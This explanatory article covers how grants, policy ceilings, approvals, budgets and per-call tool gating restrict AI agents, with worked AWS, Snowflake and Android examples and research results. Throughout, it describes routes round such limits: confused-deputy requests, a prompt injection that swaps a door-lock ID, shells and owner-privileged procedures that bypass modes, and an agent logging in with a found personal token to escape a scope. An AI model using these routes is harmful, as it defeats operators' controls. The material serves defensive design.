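# How permissions and resource limits restrict AI agents without revoking their formal permissions

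## Permission, authority and ability in AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions, such as reading files, querying a database or sending messages, to carry out a task set by a person. A user or a company gives the agent the permissions it needs to act, but the agent may be unable to use a permission that is still on record. A company-wide policy may override the permission, or a sandbox (an environment whose operating system or virtual machine blocks access outside set limits) may prevent the action. The agent may also lack a required approval or have used up its budget, which is a cap on the total tokens, tool calls, time, computation or money that a run may use.

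Whether such restrictions reduce what an agent can do depends on what "can do" means. Computer security and the logic of rules and institutions have separate terms for several of its possible meanings, and most of these terms predate language models.

### How an agent acts

An agent's language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the surrounding software turns that text into action in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens in response. The response is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to run something, such as a shell command that lists a directory. The software runs the command, appends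 the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model responds without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each query sends the whole conversation back to the model, so the prompt keeps growing. This is one reason agents use up tokens, the unit in which providers meter a model's computation, faster than a newcomer might expect.

Engineers call the software around a model a harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. To use a file or a table, the model must emit a request, which other software carries out or refuses. Policies, approvals and sandboxes act between the request and its effect, while budgets cap how much work a run may do.

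For example, an analyst at a retail company might start a data-analysis agent under her own account, so that it inherits her right to read and write every table in the sales database, run shell commands on an analysis server and send email. She asks it to find out why returns rose in March and to send the finance team a one-page summary. The agent's rights go far beyond what this job requires. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, made the same complaint about ordinary operating systems, where a game of Solitaire runs with all of its user's permissions. The game could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

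Part of the excess, on their account, comes from the way programs receive names. The Unix command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes the copying program two pieces of text, so the program must be able to open any file the user might name. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files first and passes them on, so the program needs access only to those two. The data-analysis agent has the same problem as cp, to a greater degree, because its instructions arrive in ordinary language and nobody knows in advance which tables "why returns rose in March" will involve.

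### Permission and authority

A formal permission, or grant, is a policy entry that allows a user or agent to perform an operation on a resource. For example, a grant may allow an analyst to write to the table of orders. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly, and the broader term "authority" for all the effects it may cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

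Miller and Shapiro's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and a Unix file called /etc/passwd. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not. But Alice also has permission to talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without permission, and neither program has broken a rule. They adapted the distinction from the computer scientists Bishop and Snyder, who had separated *de jure* transfer, in which a right itself passes to someone under the rules, from *de facto* transfer, in which only the information does.

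Whether Bob has permission now is easy to look up because it depends only on the current grants. Whether he will end up with authority also depends on how every program on the paths between him and the file behaves, which nobody can predict in general. An administrator can still compute a cautious outer bound on his authority by assuming that every intermediary will pass on whatever it can, and can tighten the bound with knowledge of how some of them behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined permission, authority and these bounds.

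With AI agents, some intermediaries are language models. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who has no access to the HR database and asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so if it runs the query with its own rights, the employee gets the salaries. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. It also happens between agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers language models especially prone to it because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds a variant in which an agent cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it.

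The data-analysis agent could be on either side of such an exchange. An intern without database access might write to it and receive the order records. Or the agent might have no permission to access the company's ledger, while an accounting program posts any correctly formatted entry it receives by email. The agent could then change the ledger using only its permission to send email. An auditor who read only the ledger's access list would not find the agent listed.

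Sources define authority differently. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the scope of resources that someone may access and the effects they may produce, so policy confers it. Miller and Shapiro use the term for the effects someone can actually cause. Their definition is more useful for judging a restriction, because a restriction that leaves the same effect reachable by another path changes a permission without changing authority.

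*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and works out which participants, alone or together, could bring each one about under the various settings of three coding agents. One of these agents, OpenCode, has a Build mode and a Plan mode, and Plan mode withholds the ordinary file-editing tool from the main agent. In either mode, a single participant could still bring about each of the same 537 outcomes, because Plan mode keeps the shell, which can edit files, and lets the main agent delegate to helper agents that have their own shells. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, Plan mode removes the shell, and the count was 76, compared with 552 in the other modes. These figures show that a mode's name is poor evidence of what it prevents. They cover only outcomes the researchers chose, and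 they measure what each setting makes possible, not how often a model would take an indirect route.

### Three senses of "can"

Suppose someone at the retail company says the agent can delete the orders table. They might mean that the command would succeed, that a deletion by this agent would count as a valid change to the company's records, or that no rule forbids it. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, distinguish these as physical capability, institutional power and permission.

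Physical capability is what an agent can practically do. Institutional power is the standing an institution's rules give an agent to create facts that exist only under those rules, such as a contract or the end of a meeting. Anyone can bang a mallet on a table, but doing so closes a meeting only if that person has the power to close it. An agent has permission if the rules allow the act, but it may have the power to do something the rules forbid. In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot borrow an example from the logician Makinson, in which a priest marries a couple without obtaining a promise that church authorities require of them. He had no permission and may be reprimanded, but the couple are married. If the priest is ill in bed, he still has the power to marry people but lacks the capability.

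Artikis and Sergot work mostly with NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital information online. One act in it, a merchant sending a price quote to a consumer, is enough to show each sense without the other two.

- Capability alone: a program that does not hold the role of merchant transmits a message that looks like a quote. It has no permission to do so, and no consumer can turn the message into a contract by accepting it.
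- Power alone: the rules let a merchant make a valid quote to any consumer, but forbid further unsolicited quotes to a consumer who has already had ten. A merchant that has reached ten, and whose connection then fails, can no longer send a quote and would break a rule by sending one. It still has the power, because a quote from it would be valid.
- Permission alone: the rules are different, and a quote has force only if the consumer asked for one. A merchant that has sent few unsolicited quotes may send another without penalty, as advertising, but it creates nothing that the consumer could accept. If the connection fails too, permission is all the merchant has left.

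In *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich observe that computer systems generally treat the lack of permission to do something as the lack of power to do it. They cite the command that grants privileges to users of a MySQL database. If an analyst without the write privilege tries to write to the database, her command fails, but she commits no offence. Granting a privilege in this technical sense gives a user both the permission and the power to act.

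A language-model agent may be able to do things it is not permitted to do, because operators give it some of its rules in prose. A prompt that tells the agent not to modify the orders table forbids the change but does not remove the agent's ability to make it. The agent is then like the former priests Sileno and colleagues mention, who keep their sacramental powers under canon law but may not use them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that role prompts may steer behaviour but do not by themselves set an enforceable boundary. It also says that a research agent may be technically able to compose a valid order to a broker without being authorized to place it.

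Artikis and colleagues describe two ways a designer can do more than prohibit an act, using an automated auction as an example. The auction house can block the transmission of forbidden bids, which removes a capability, or it can change the definition of a valid bid so that forbidden ones have no effect, which removes a power. A sandbox resembles the first method, and an overriding policy resembles the second. Artikis and colleagues think the opportunities for preventing forbidden acts outright are usually very limited, which is why systems also need sanctions.

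Whether a spent budget limits an agent's ability or its permission depends partly on where the designer puts the check. In Artikis and Sergot's version of NetBill, a consumer can send a payment order only if its available funds cover the price, so an empty account takes away that capability. Their rule about accepting a quote applies the same test to permission. A consumer without enough funds is not permitted to accept, but if it accepts anyway, the contract binds it.

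### When a grant takes effect

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, brings grants, policies, approvals and budgets together in a single rule. Agent libOS is a runtime, a layer of software that stands between language-model agents and the files, shells and remote services they use. For a process p that makes a request r, the rule is:

OpAdmit(p, r) ≡ live(p) ∧ cap(C_p, r) ∧ ceiling(M_p, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

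The sign ∧ means "and", so the operation runs only if all six conditions hold. C_p is the set of grants that the process has. Zhang calls these grants Capabilities, an old computer security term unrelated to physical capability in the sense of Artikis and colleagues. M_p is the ceiling for the current task. A ceiling is a policy that limits which grants take effect and adds none of its own. The effective permission is the set of grants that remain after every ceiling and denial has been applied.

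The table applies the rule to the data-analysis agent, with one invented failure for each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | A failure for the data-analysis agent |
|---|---|---|
| live | The process is running | An operator has terminated the run |
| cap | A grant covers the operation and the resource | The agent tries to read the payroll database, on which the analyst has no rights |
| ceiling | The task ceiling allows the operation | The ceiling for the question about returns allows reading tables, and the agent tries to write to one |
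| policyOrHuman | A fixed policy or a person approves | An email to an outside address needs the analyst's consent, and she has gone home |
| budget | Enough of the budget is left | The run has used all of its 200 tool calls |
| primitive | A concrete operation of the runtime carries the request out | Nobody has connected a mail service, so no operation for sending exists |

The analyst's grants change only in the second row. In the other five, a database administrator who looked up the analyst's rights on the evening of the failure would find that she and the agent acting for her may still read and write every table, even though the agent cannot exercise that permission.

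Each condition must be met separately. A high ceiling does not create a grant, and neither does an approval. If the analyst clicks "yes" on a request to read the payroll database, the runtime still refuses because the second condition is false. Designs differ on whether an approval can expand a grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* counts as an approval any explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the agent's grant, so a click can widen what the agent may do. In Agent libOS, an approval satisfies only its own condition, and one-time authority is a separate grant that expires after a single use. This stricter design is less convenient, but it prevents a hurried click from giving the agent a right that nobody meant it to have.

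Zhang writes that a budget likewise "does not authorize the operation it measures". An agent with a million tokens left still cannot use the payroll database without a grant on it. If an agent has grants on every sales table but no calls left, increasing its budget immediately lets it use those grants again, but never adds new ones. The runtime checks the budget before an operation starts and reserves the most that the operation could use.

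Agent libOS applies a second rule to data that leaves the system, including the agent's email. The rule compares labels on the data with the recipient's clearance, so an agent that is allowed to read the order records and to send email is not necessarily allowed to email those records.

Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks and found no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119. This was a small test by the system's author, and Zhang presents the results as a description of one configuration. The paper also says that a refusal is evidence only that the runtime stopped one action passing through it, not that the effect is impossible on that machine.

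### Unusable permissions and lost abilities

Zhang's caveat leads to the question that the rule leaves open: does an unusable permission mean a lost ability?

Suppose the ceiling blocks the agent from writing to the orders table. If the analysis server holds a saved database password, and shell commands run there without passing through the runtime, the agent can still write to the table from the shell. The ceiling has then reduced the agent's effective permission but not its authority, as with OpenCode's Plan mode. If there is no such path, the restriction reduces the agent's practical ability, meaning the outcomes it can bring about in this deployment with its present tools, limits and budget. The test is the state of the table at the end of the run. Anthropic makes the same distinction in evaluations, where an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the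 reservation exists in the database.

Even a restriction with no loopholes leaves the model unchanged, and if somebody lifts the ceiling, the agent can write to the table on its next call. The model's latent ability is what it could bring about without the limits, and no condition in Zhang's rule reduces it. Philosophical accounts of freedom differ on whether a person or program has "lost" an ability if it would succeed with the obstacle removed.

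Budgets complicate the matter further because they limit how much an agent can do without ruling out any particular action. Useful and harmful tasks may require different amounts of the budget. An agent limited to 200 tool calls may run out before it can explain the March returns, but it needs only one call to delete the orders table.

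## Policies that override a grant without revoking it

The simplest way to make a grant unusable without deleting it is to add a second policy that takes precedence. *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a documentation page from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a user called Shirley. One policy grants her the right to create user accounts. A second policy, called a permissions boundary, limits her to file storage, monitoring and virtual servers. Her grant stays on record, but when she tries to create an account, the request fails because the boundary does not include that operation. She cannot use storage, monitoring or servers either, because a boundary grants nothing and no other policy gives her access to them.

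### How AWS decides on a request

AWS starts from refusal. Apart from the root user, the account's all-powerful owner login, nobody can do anything until a policy allows it. For a request within a single account, AWS (2025) describes the following checks:

1. AWS searches every policy that applies to the request for a statement denying it. A single match ends the process with a refusal.
2. It checks the organization's resource control policies, which cap what anyone may do to the resources in an account.
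3. It checks the organization's service control policies, which cap what the account's users and roles may do. If the organization has such policies and they do not allow the operation, AWS refuses.
4. It reads the policy attached to the resource itself, such as a storage bucket's list of who may read it. For some requesters, an "allow" here settles the matter.
5. It looks for a grant in the identity policies, which administrators attach to a user, a group or a role. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a temporary session.)
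6. If the user or role has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow the operation as well.
7. If the program that opened a temporary session attached a session policy to it, that policy must also allow the operation.

In AWS, only identity policies and the resource's own policy grant permissions. The organization's policies, the permissions boundary and the session policy limit what those grants allow. A limiting policy can block an operation by not allowing it, which AWS calls an implicit deny, or by containing a statement that denies it, which is an explicit deny. Resource control policies can block an operation only with an explicit deny, because AWS automatically attaches one that allows everything and that nobody can detach.

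An explicit deny overrides any grant because AWS checks for denials first and stops if it finds one. This makes denials useful for exceptions. To let its staff use every storage bucket except the one that holds its logs, a company can allow storage in general and deny the log bucket. If someone later adds a grant on that bucket, the grant has no effect. If grants could override denials, the company would have to inspect every later policy.

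In the basic case, a formula gives the effective permissions:

E = (G ∩ O ∩ B ∩ S) \ D

G is the set of operations that some policy grants, O is what the organization's policies allow, B is what the boundary allows, S is what the session policy allows, and D is the set of explicit denials. The sign ∩ keeps only the operations found in both sets, and \ removes the operations in D. If a ceiling (O, B or S) is missing, it counts as allowing everything. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a grant in either an identity policy or a resource's policy is enough, but every ceiling has to allow the operation.

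Suppose the retail company keeps exports of its sales records in S3 (AWS's file storage), and the data-analysis agent works on them in a session of an AWS role. The table applies the formula to five operations.

| Operation | Grant | Organization | Boundary | Session policy | Explicit deny | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file (s3:GetObject) | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | No | Runs |
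| Write a file (s3:PutObject) | Yes | Allows | Allows | Omits | No | Refused |
| Delete a file (s3:DeleteObject) | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Yes | Refused |
| Create a user (iam:CreateUser) | Yes | Allows | Omits | Omits | No | Refused |
| Read server metrics (cloudwatch:GetMetricData) | No | Allows | Allows | Allows | No | Refused |

The agent has grants to create users and to read, write and delete files. The boundary blocks creating users, the session policy blocks writing files, and the denial blocks deleting them, so the agent can only read files. Every policy that caps the agent's permissions allows it to read server metrics, but it cannot do so because no policy grants that permission.

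### When a resource's own policy gets past a boundary

Unlike the formula, AWS does not treat all grants alike. Its documentation on boundaries describes a new employee whose boundary allows storage and a few other services, explicitly denies access to the log bucket, and omits the service that stores passwords and other secrets. If somebody changes the log bucket's policy to let him write there, he still cannot, because of the explicit deny. But if somebody changes the policy on a stored secret to let him read it, he can, because an omission from a boundary does not limit what a resource's policy grants directly to a user in the same account.

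For temporary sessions, the result depends on whom the resource's policy names. If it names the role, the boundary and the session policy still apply. If it names the particular session, neither can block the operation by omission. Let R be the operations that resource policies grant to a user or session by name, and G all other grants. The formula then becomes:

E = (O ∩ ((G ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R)) \ D

The sign ∪ combines two sets. In the example above, a bucket policy that named the agent's session could let it write files, even though the session policy doesn't grant write access. A similar entry for deleting files would have no effect because deletion is explicitly denied. The organization's policies would still apply to both. An administrator who wants a boundary that resource owners can't override must therefore write explicit denials into it.

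Boundaries also leave some indirect routes open. In another example in the same documentation, an administrator lets a colleague create user accounts. The colleague's boundary allows no storage operations, so he cannot use his grant to list a storage bucket's contents. But he can create a user with storage access and issue access keys for that user. AWS notes that the administrator "effectively trusts" him with storage. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the boundary removes his effective permission but leaves him the authority.

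### A ceiling that applies only to agents

A permissions boundary applies to a user or role whether a person or an agent is making the request. If an agent works under a person's account, a boundary strict enough for the agent would also stop the person from doing her job. Snowflake, a cloud database company, says that before September 2026 its customers had no built-in way to give an agent narrower access than its user. They had to build a separate set of roles for the agent or interfere with the user's own login.

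Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope limits what an agent can do on a user's behalf. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), the version that administrators control became generally available on 3 September 2026. A version that users can apply to their own chats with CoCo, Snowflake's agent, followed on 14 September. A scope does not change the roles through which users get their privileges. While an agent is active, it can use only the privileges that the user has and the scope allows. Like the task ceilings in Agent libOS, a scope never adds privileges.

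Snowflake reports that several early customers settled on a pattern it calls "read everywhere, write only to sandbox", where a sandbox is a database set aside for experiments. Suppose the retail company's sales database runs on Snowflake, and the administrator writes a scope that lets agents read data and run stored programs anywhere in the account, but write only to the sandbox database and to each user's personal database. The data-analysis agent can read the March orders and returns and save intermediate results in an existing sandbox table. If it tries to correct a row in the orders table, Snowflake blocks the change, even though the analyst's role has the necessary grant. The analyst can still make the same correction herself in an ordinary query window.

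Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope is Now Generally Available*, tried this the day after the release. He gave a test role permission to write to a mock production database and a sandbox. Without a scope, CoCo successfully ran all seven of his SQL statements, including one that added a row to the production orders table and one that created a new table beside it. He then applied a scope like the one above and ran matching statements in CoCo and in a query window, with the same user and role. They all succeeded in the query window. In CoCo, Snowflake blocked both changes to production but let the agent read production, add a row to the sandbox and run stored programs.

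Snowflake also blocked CoCo from creating a table in the sandbox, although Kawabata's role permitted it. The "data write" privilege covers only putting data into existing tables. Creating a table requires the "object management" privilege, and the command worked once Kawabata added that for the sandbox. The data-analysis agent would probably have the same problem the first time it needed a new table for its results.

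One person ran the test on one account, but it isolates the effect of the scope well because nothing else differed between the two windows. It did not cover stored programs that run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's. Kawabata's stored procedure ran with the caller's privileges and only returned a line of text. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* warns that programs with their owner's privileges can still modify tables when an agent runs them under a read-only scope. Snowflake therefore leaves stored procedures out of one of its ready-made read-only scopes. If the retail company has a procedure that corrects orders with its owner's privileges, and the analyst is allowed to run it, her agent could change the orders table by calling it.

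Similarly, an administrator can use a scope to stop agents from switching to a powerful role, but this doesn't always remove the role's privileges, because Snowflake roles can inherit privileges from one another. If the analyst's main role inherits from the blocked role, the agent keeps all the inherited privileges. To remove them, the administrator has to block the main role too, or list the few roles that agents may use.

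### When a session is not recognized as an agent's

A scope that an administrator applies through a session policy takes effect only when Snowflake recognizes that an agent is active. According to Snowflake's *Agent identity*, the platform always recognizes its own agents and those that connect through a Snowflake-managed server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. It also recognizes accounts that an administrator has created specifically for agents, and outside applications that are registered as agents or issued an agent token.

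If the analyst instead copies her personal access token into a script that runs an agent, Snowflake treats the agent's queries as hers. It doesn't apply the scope, so the agent can write to every table that she can. Snowflake's query log has a column for the type of agent behind each query, but that column would presumably be empty for this agent. An administrator investigating a damaged table could then conclude that the analyst had damaged it by hand.

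AWS has the same difficulty. A post on its security blog shows how to deny file deletions only when the request comes through one of AWS's managed MCP servers. Those servers label each request, and the policy denies deletions that carry the label, so the user can still delete files directly. Another AWS post explains that servers customers run themselves do not add the label automatically. Customers have to change the server's code to add their own label and write policies that check for it. Until they do, the agent's requests look the same as the user's.

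Companies can attach the limit to the credential, so that it applies whether or not the system detects an agent. In Snowflake, for example, an application can request a temporary access token with a built-in scope that applies to every session opened with that token. This protects the company only if the agent has no other credential. An agent that finds the analyst's personal token on the analysis server could log in with that instead.

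### Silent refusals on Android

AWS and Snowflake reject a blocked request with an error. The error message in Kawabata's test included the name of the scope, the table and the missing privilege. Android can also block an operation without reporting an error.

For each permission that users can switch on and off, Android keeps a second setting called an app op. According to Android Developers' *AppOpsManager*, a request raises a SecurityException if the app lacks the permission, but if the app has the permission and the app op is set to "ignored", the request appears to go through and has no real effect. An app that asks for location updates, for instance, never receives any. A SecurityException, by contrast, is an error that usually crashes the app unless its code handles it.

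Up to Android 5, an app received all the permissions it asked for when the user installed it. Android 6.0, released in 2015, let users turn permissions off afterwards. For older apps, Google did this by overriding the permission without revoking it, because many of them had no code for handling a refusal. Their developers had had no reason to expect one. Android Advocate (2015), a blog for developers, explained before the release that when a user turned a permission off, these apps would not crash but would receive an empty set of data, for example as if the user had no contacts.

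Android left the permission itself in place for apps that didn't support the new system. A comment in its source code, in a copy hosted by the e Foundation, reads "we never revoke permissions but disable app ops" for such apps. The switch in the phone's settings therefore worked only if the permission had an app op behind it. Ganov (2015) noted in *Don't show permission with no app ops* that turning off permissions without one had no effect. Google removed their switches from the settings screen for older apps.

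The silent method kept old apps running, but it could confuse their developers. CommonsWare's *Runtime Permissions, ACTION_PICK, and Contacts* (2015) describes an app that had permission to read contacts but did not need it for what it was doing. When the user turned the permission off on Android 6.0, the app received an empty result and no error. Android had blocked access that the app could have had without the permission, so one suggested fix was to stop requesting it.

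An app that shows an empty contact list does little harm, and the user who flipped the switch can guess why. A silent refusal is riskier with an agent, which may draw conclusions from the missing data. If a database gave the data-analysis agent an empty returns table, the agent might tell the finance team that customers had sent nothing back in March. An error would at least let the agent report that it could not read the table.

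Snowflake lets administrators write policies that hide certain rows or mask the values in a column whenever an agent is active, without revoking any grant. This is a sensible way to protect customers' names from an agent that only needs to count returns. But a policy that hid all the returns from one region would make the agent's total too low, and the result might not show that anything was missing. For data that affects the answer, an explicit error is safer, although a detailed message also shows a hostile program which rule it needs to get around.

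### What administrators need to check

An administrator who reads only the grants will overestimate what users and agents can do. Shirley would appear able to create accounts, and an old Android app would appear able to read contacts. Android's permission-checking code checks the grant first and then the app op, and it returns a separate result when an app has the permission but the app op blocks it. A person reviewing access may not be able to check both. On AWS, for example, they may have to ask the organization's administrator whether an organization-wide policy is blocking a request.

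An administrator who reads only the user's grants and boundary can also underestimate what the user can do. On AWS, the employee who could read a stored secret got that access from the secret's own policy, which an administrator would miss by looking only at the employee's account. An administrator could also overlook a Snowflake procedure that writes to a table on the agent's behalf. A reviewer therefore has to check whether a particular operation would succeed in a particular kind of session.

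Access can also change without a new grant. If an administrator removes a permissions boundary, every grant it was blocking takes effect immediately, unless another policy blocks it. An alert for new grants will not detect this change.

An administrator can remove a limit by accident. In Snowflake, a session policy attached to a particular user replaces the account-wide one. Suppose an administrator gives the analyst her own session policy to change her session timeout, but doesn't include a scope. Her agents then have all her privileges again, although the account-wide scope still restricts everyone else's agents.

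A policy that blocks agents can stop working even if the customer doesn't change it. AWS used to have separate permissions for using its MCP server, and customers could block agents by denying those permissions. AWS has since stopped checking them, and the old denials "no longer have any effect", according to its troubleshooting guide. The denials are still in customers' policies, where an auditor could easily mistake them for working protection. AWS tells customers to replace them with denials based on the mark that its servers now add to requests.

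A tightened ceiling may take effect later than an administrator expects. According to Snowflake's documentation, a change to a named scope applies from the next request, even in sessions already open. Kawabata, however, reports that his changes did not apply to conversations already open in CoCo, and he started a new one for each test. Until that difference is resolved, an administrator who needs to stop an agent from writing to a table should end the agent's session as well as change the scope.

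Because blocked grants can take effect again in these ways, AWS's advice to remove unused access still applies to users who have a ceiling. If neither the analyst nor her agent ever needs to write to a table, the administrator should revoke the write grant. The analyst corrects the orders table herself, so the company has to keep that grant and rely on the ceiling to stop the agent.

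## Limits on individual tool calls

A permissions boundary or session scope usually sets the same limits for a whole run, but an agent's needs change as it works. The data-analysis agent needs the orders and returns tables while it looks for the cause of the March returns, and it needs the email tool once, at the end. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that software should decide what an agent may do at each tool call. A valid credential shows which agent is calling, but not whether the person who set the task wanted this action.

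### Five places to narrow a call

An operator can narrow the data-analysis agent's calls at five levels:

- Which tools the model sees: the harness leaves the email tool off the list while the agent is still studying returns.
- Whether the current step may use a tool: the email tool works only after the analyst has confirmed the recipient.
- Which arguments a tool accepts: the email tool sends only to the finance team's address, and the database tool runs only queries that read the orders and returns tables.
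- How much data comes back: a query returns counts by product and week, without customers' names.
- What a sub-agent (a helper that the agent starts) inherits: a sub-agent that draws the chart receives the weekly counts and a drawing tool, with no access to the database or email.

Limits on arguments matter because an agent can call the right tool with the wrong arguments. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* by testing CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID. The agent made the planned calls with that ID, which gave the attacker access.

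Limits on returned data are hard to enforce one call at a time. If each query may return up to 100 customer records, an agent can copy a 40,000-record table with 400 queries, all within the limit. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization. A cap on the number of calls would help, but it would also stop long analyses that expose nobody's data.

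The same review says authority should only shrink as one agent delegates to a sub-agent. The software that checks a sub-agent also needs to know what the user originally asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear. Anything the main agent asks for therefore looks authorized. Claude Code screens the task before the main agent hands it over, and can block the handover. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions after the sub-agent finishes, but this check only adds a warning to the results.

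### Hidden tools and forbidden tools

Leaving a tool off the list the model reads does not necessarily stop the harness from running it. The model might still produce the tool's name, for example because an earlier message mentioned it, and a harness that runs every tool name it recognizes would carry out the call. The security guarantee in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) depends on the harness rejecting every call to a tool not on the current list. Without that check, hiding a tool makes a call less likely but does not change the agent's effective permission.

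Conversely, a harness can show the agent a tool but refuse every call to it. The data-analysis agent could see the email tool throughout the run, but a policy would block calls to it until the analyst confirms the recipient.

Iyer and Babu favour hiding dangerous tools as well as blocking them, to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. The model may follow those instructions and try a tool if it can see it. Hiding tools also saves tokens. They estimate that describing all 100 tools in their benchmark at every step used about 22 times as many tokens per task as describing only those their method selected. But an agent that cannot see an email tool may plan as if nobody could send an email. Hiding a tool also achieves little if another one does the same job, as the shell did in OpenCode's Plan mode.

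### Showing tools one step at a time

Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, recalculates the list of visible tools before each step. Developers write a contract for every tool before the run. The contract lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, its cost and its risk level (low, medium or high). For riskier tools, it also lists the facts that count as authorization. For example, sending an email is high-risk and requires the fact "recipient confirmed".

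During the run, the algorithm repeats these steps until the agent reaches its goal:

1. It searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads from the known facts to the goal.
2. It selects the tools in that sequence that could run next.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks its authorization.
4. If no tools remain, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could supply the missing authorization. If no trusted tool can supply it, the algorithm asks for outside help.

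The score of a sequence π is:

score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the cost of each tool, which is 1 in the experiments, and ρᵢ is its risk level, which is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. The operator sets λ, the weight given to risk. With λ at 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the algorithm chooses a low-risk route unless it is at least eight steps longer.

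Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they built with 182 tasks that use simulated email, calendar and file tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before the agent is authorized to use it, or when the task does not need it. The attack trials used these 80 tasks with three wordings of a planted instruction. The agent was a simple program that obeyed the instruction whenever it could see the tool.

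| Tools shown at each step | Average number of medium- and high-risk tools visible | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Tools able to run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tools on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

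Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks. With λ at 0.5, gating stopped every attack but blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. The penalty was too small to steer the algorithm away from short routes through high-risk tools, so it chose those routes and then hid the tools they required.

The researchers repeated the attack trials with seven language models. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time when the models saw the next tools on the shortest route, but they never succeeded with risk-aware gating. The 25% rate was the same for every model because 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut, and each model took it. The setup forced models to pick a tool where possible, so these trials are weak evidence of how well the models resist attacks without gating. Gating increased average token use by about 17%.

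The guarantee depends on who can write the authorization facts. When Iyer and Babu allowed planted text to set these facts, the success rate with gating went back to 25%. Some of the benchmark's rules are also looser than their names suggest. For example, reading a file establishes the fact "deletion approved". According to the paper, such facts come from verified metadata or explicit user action, but an operator who copied the rule carelessly could let the data-analysis agent delete any file it had read. Iyer and Babu have not yet tested the method on someone else's benchmark.

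### Following information between calls

A call that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous because of what the agent read earlier. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases during a run.

Before the run, a language model labels each tool and a person corrects the labels. The labels record whether the tool reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether the tool's output is trustworthy or personal. Agents and databases get labels too. The operator writes policies that describe a path through the graph and specify whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. At each new call, SEAgent compares the graph with the policies, starting with the most specific, and applies the first match. If none matches, the call goes ahead. AWS instead refuses anything that no policy allows, so a forgotten rule is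 more dangerous in SEAgent.

One SEAgent policy blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered outside content. If the data-analysis agent read a supplier's web page about a faulty batch and then tried to correct the orders table, the policy would block the correction, even if the page was legitimate. Another policy blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool, however many other agents are in between. In one case study, an untrusted web-browsing agent asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the call because the request started with the untrusted agent, although a check of the lock agent's own permissions would have allowed it.

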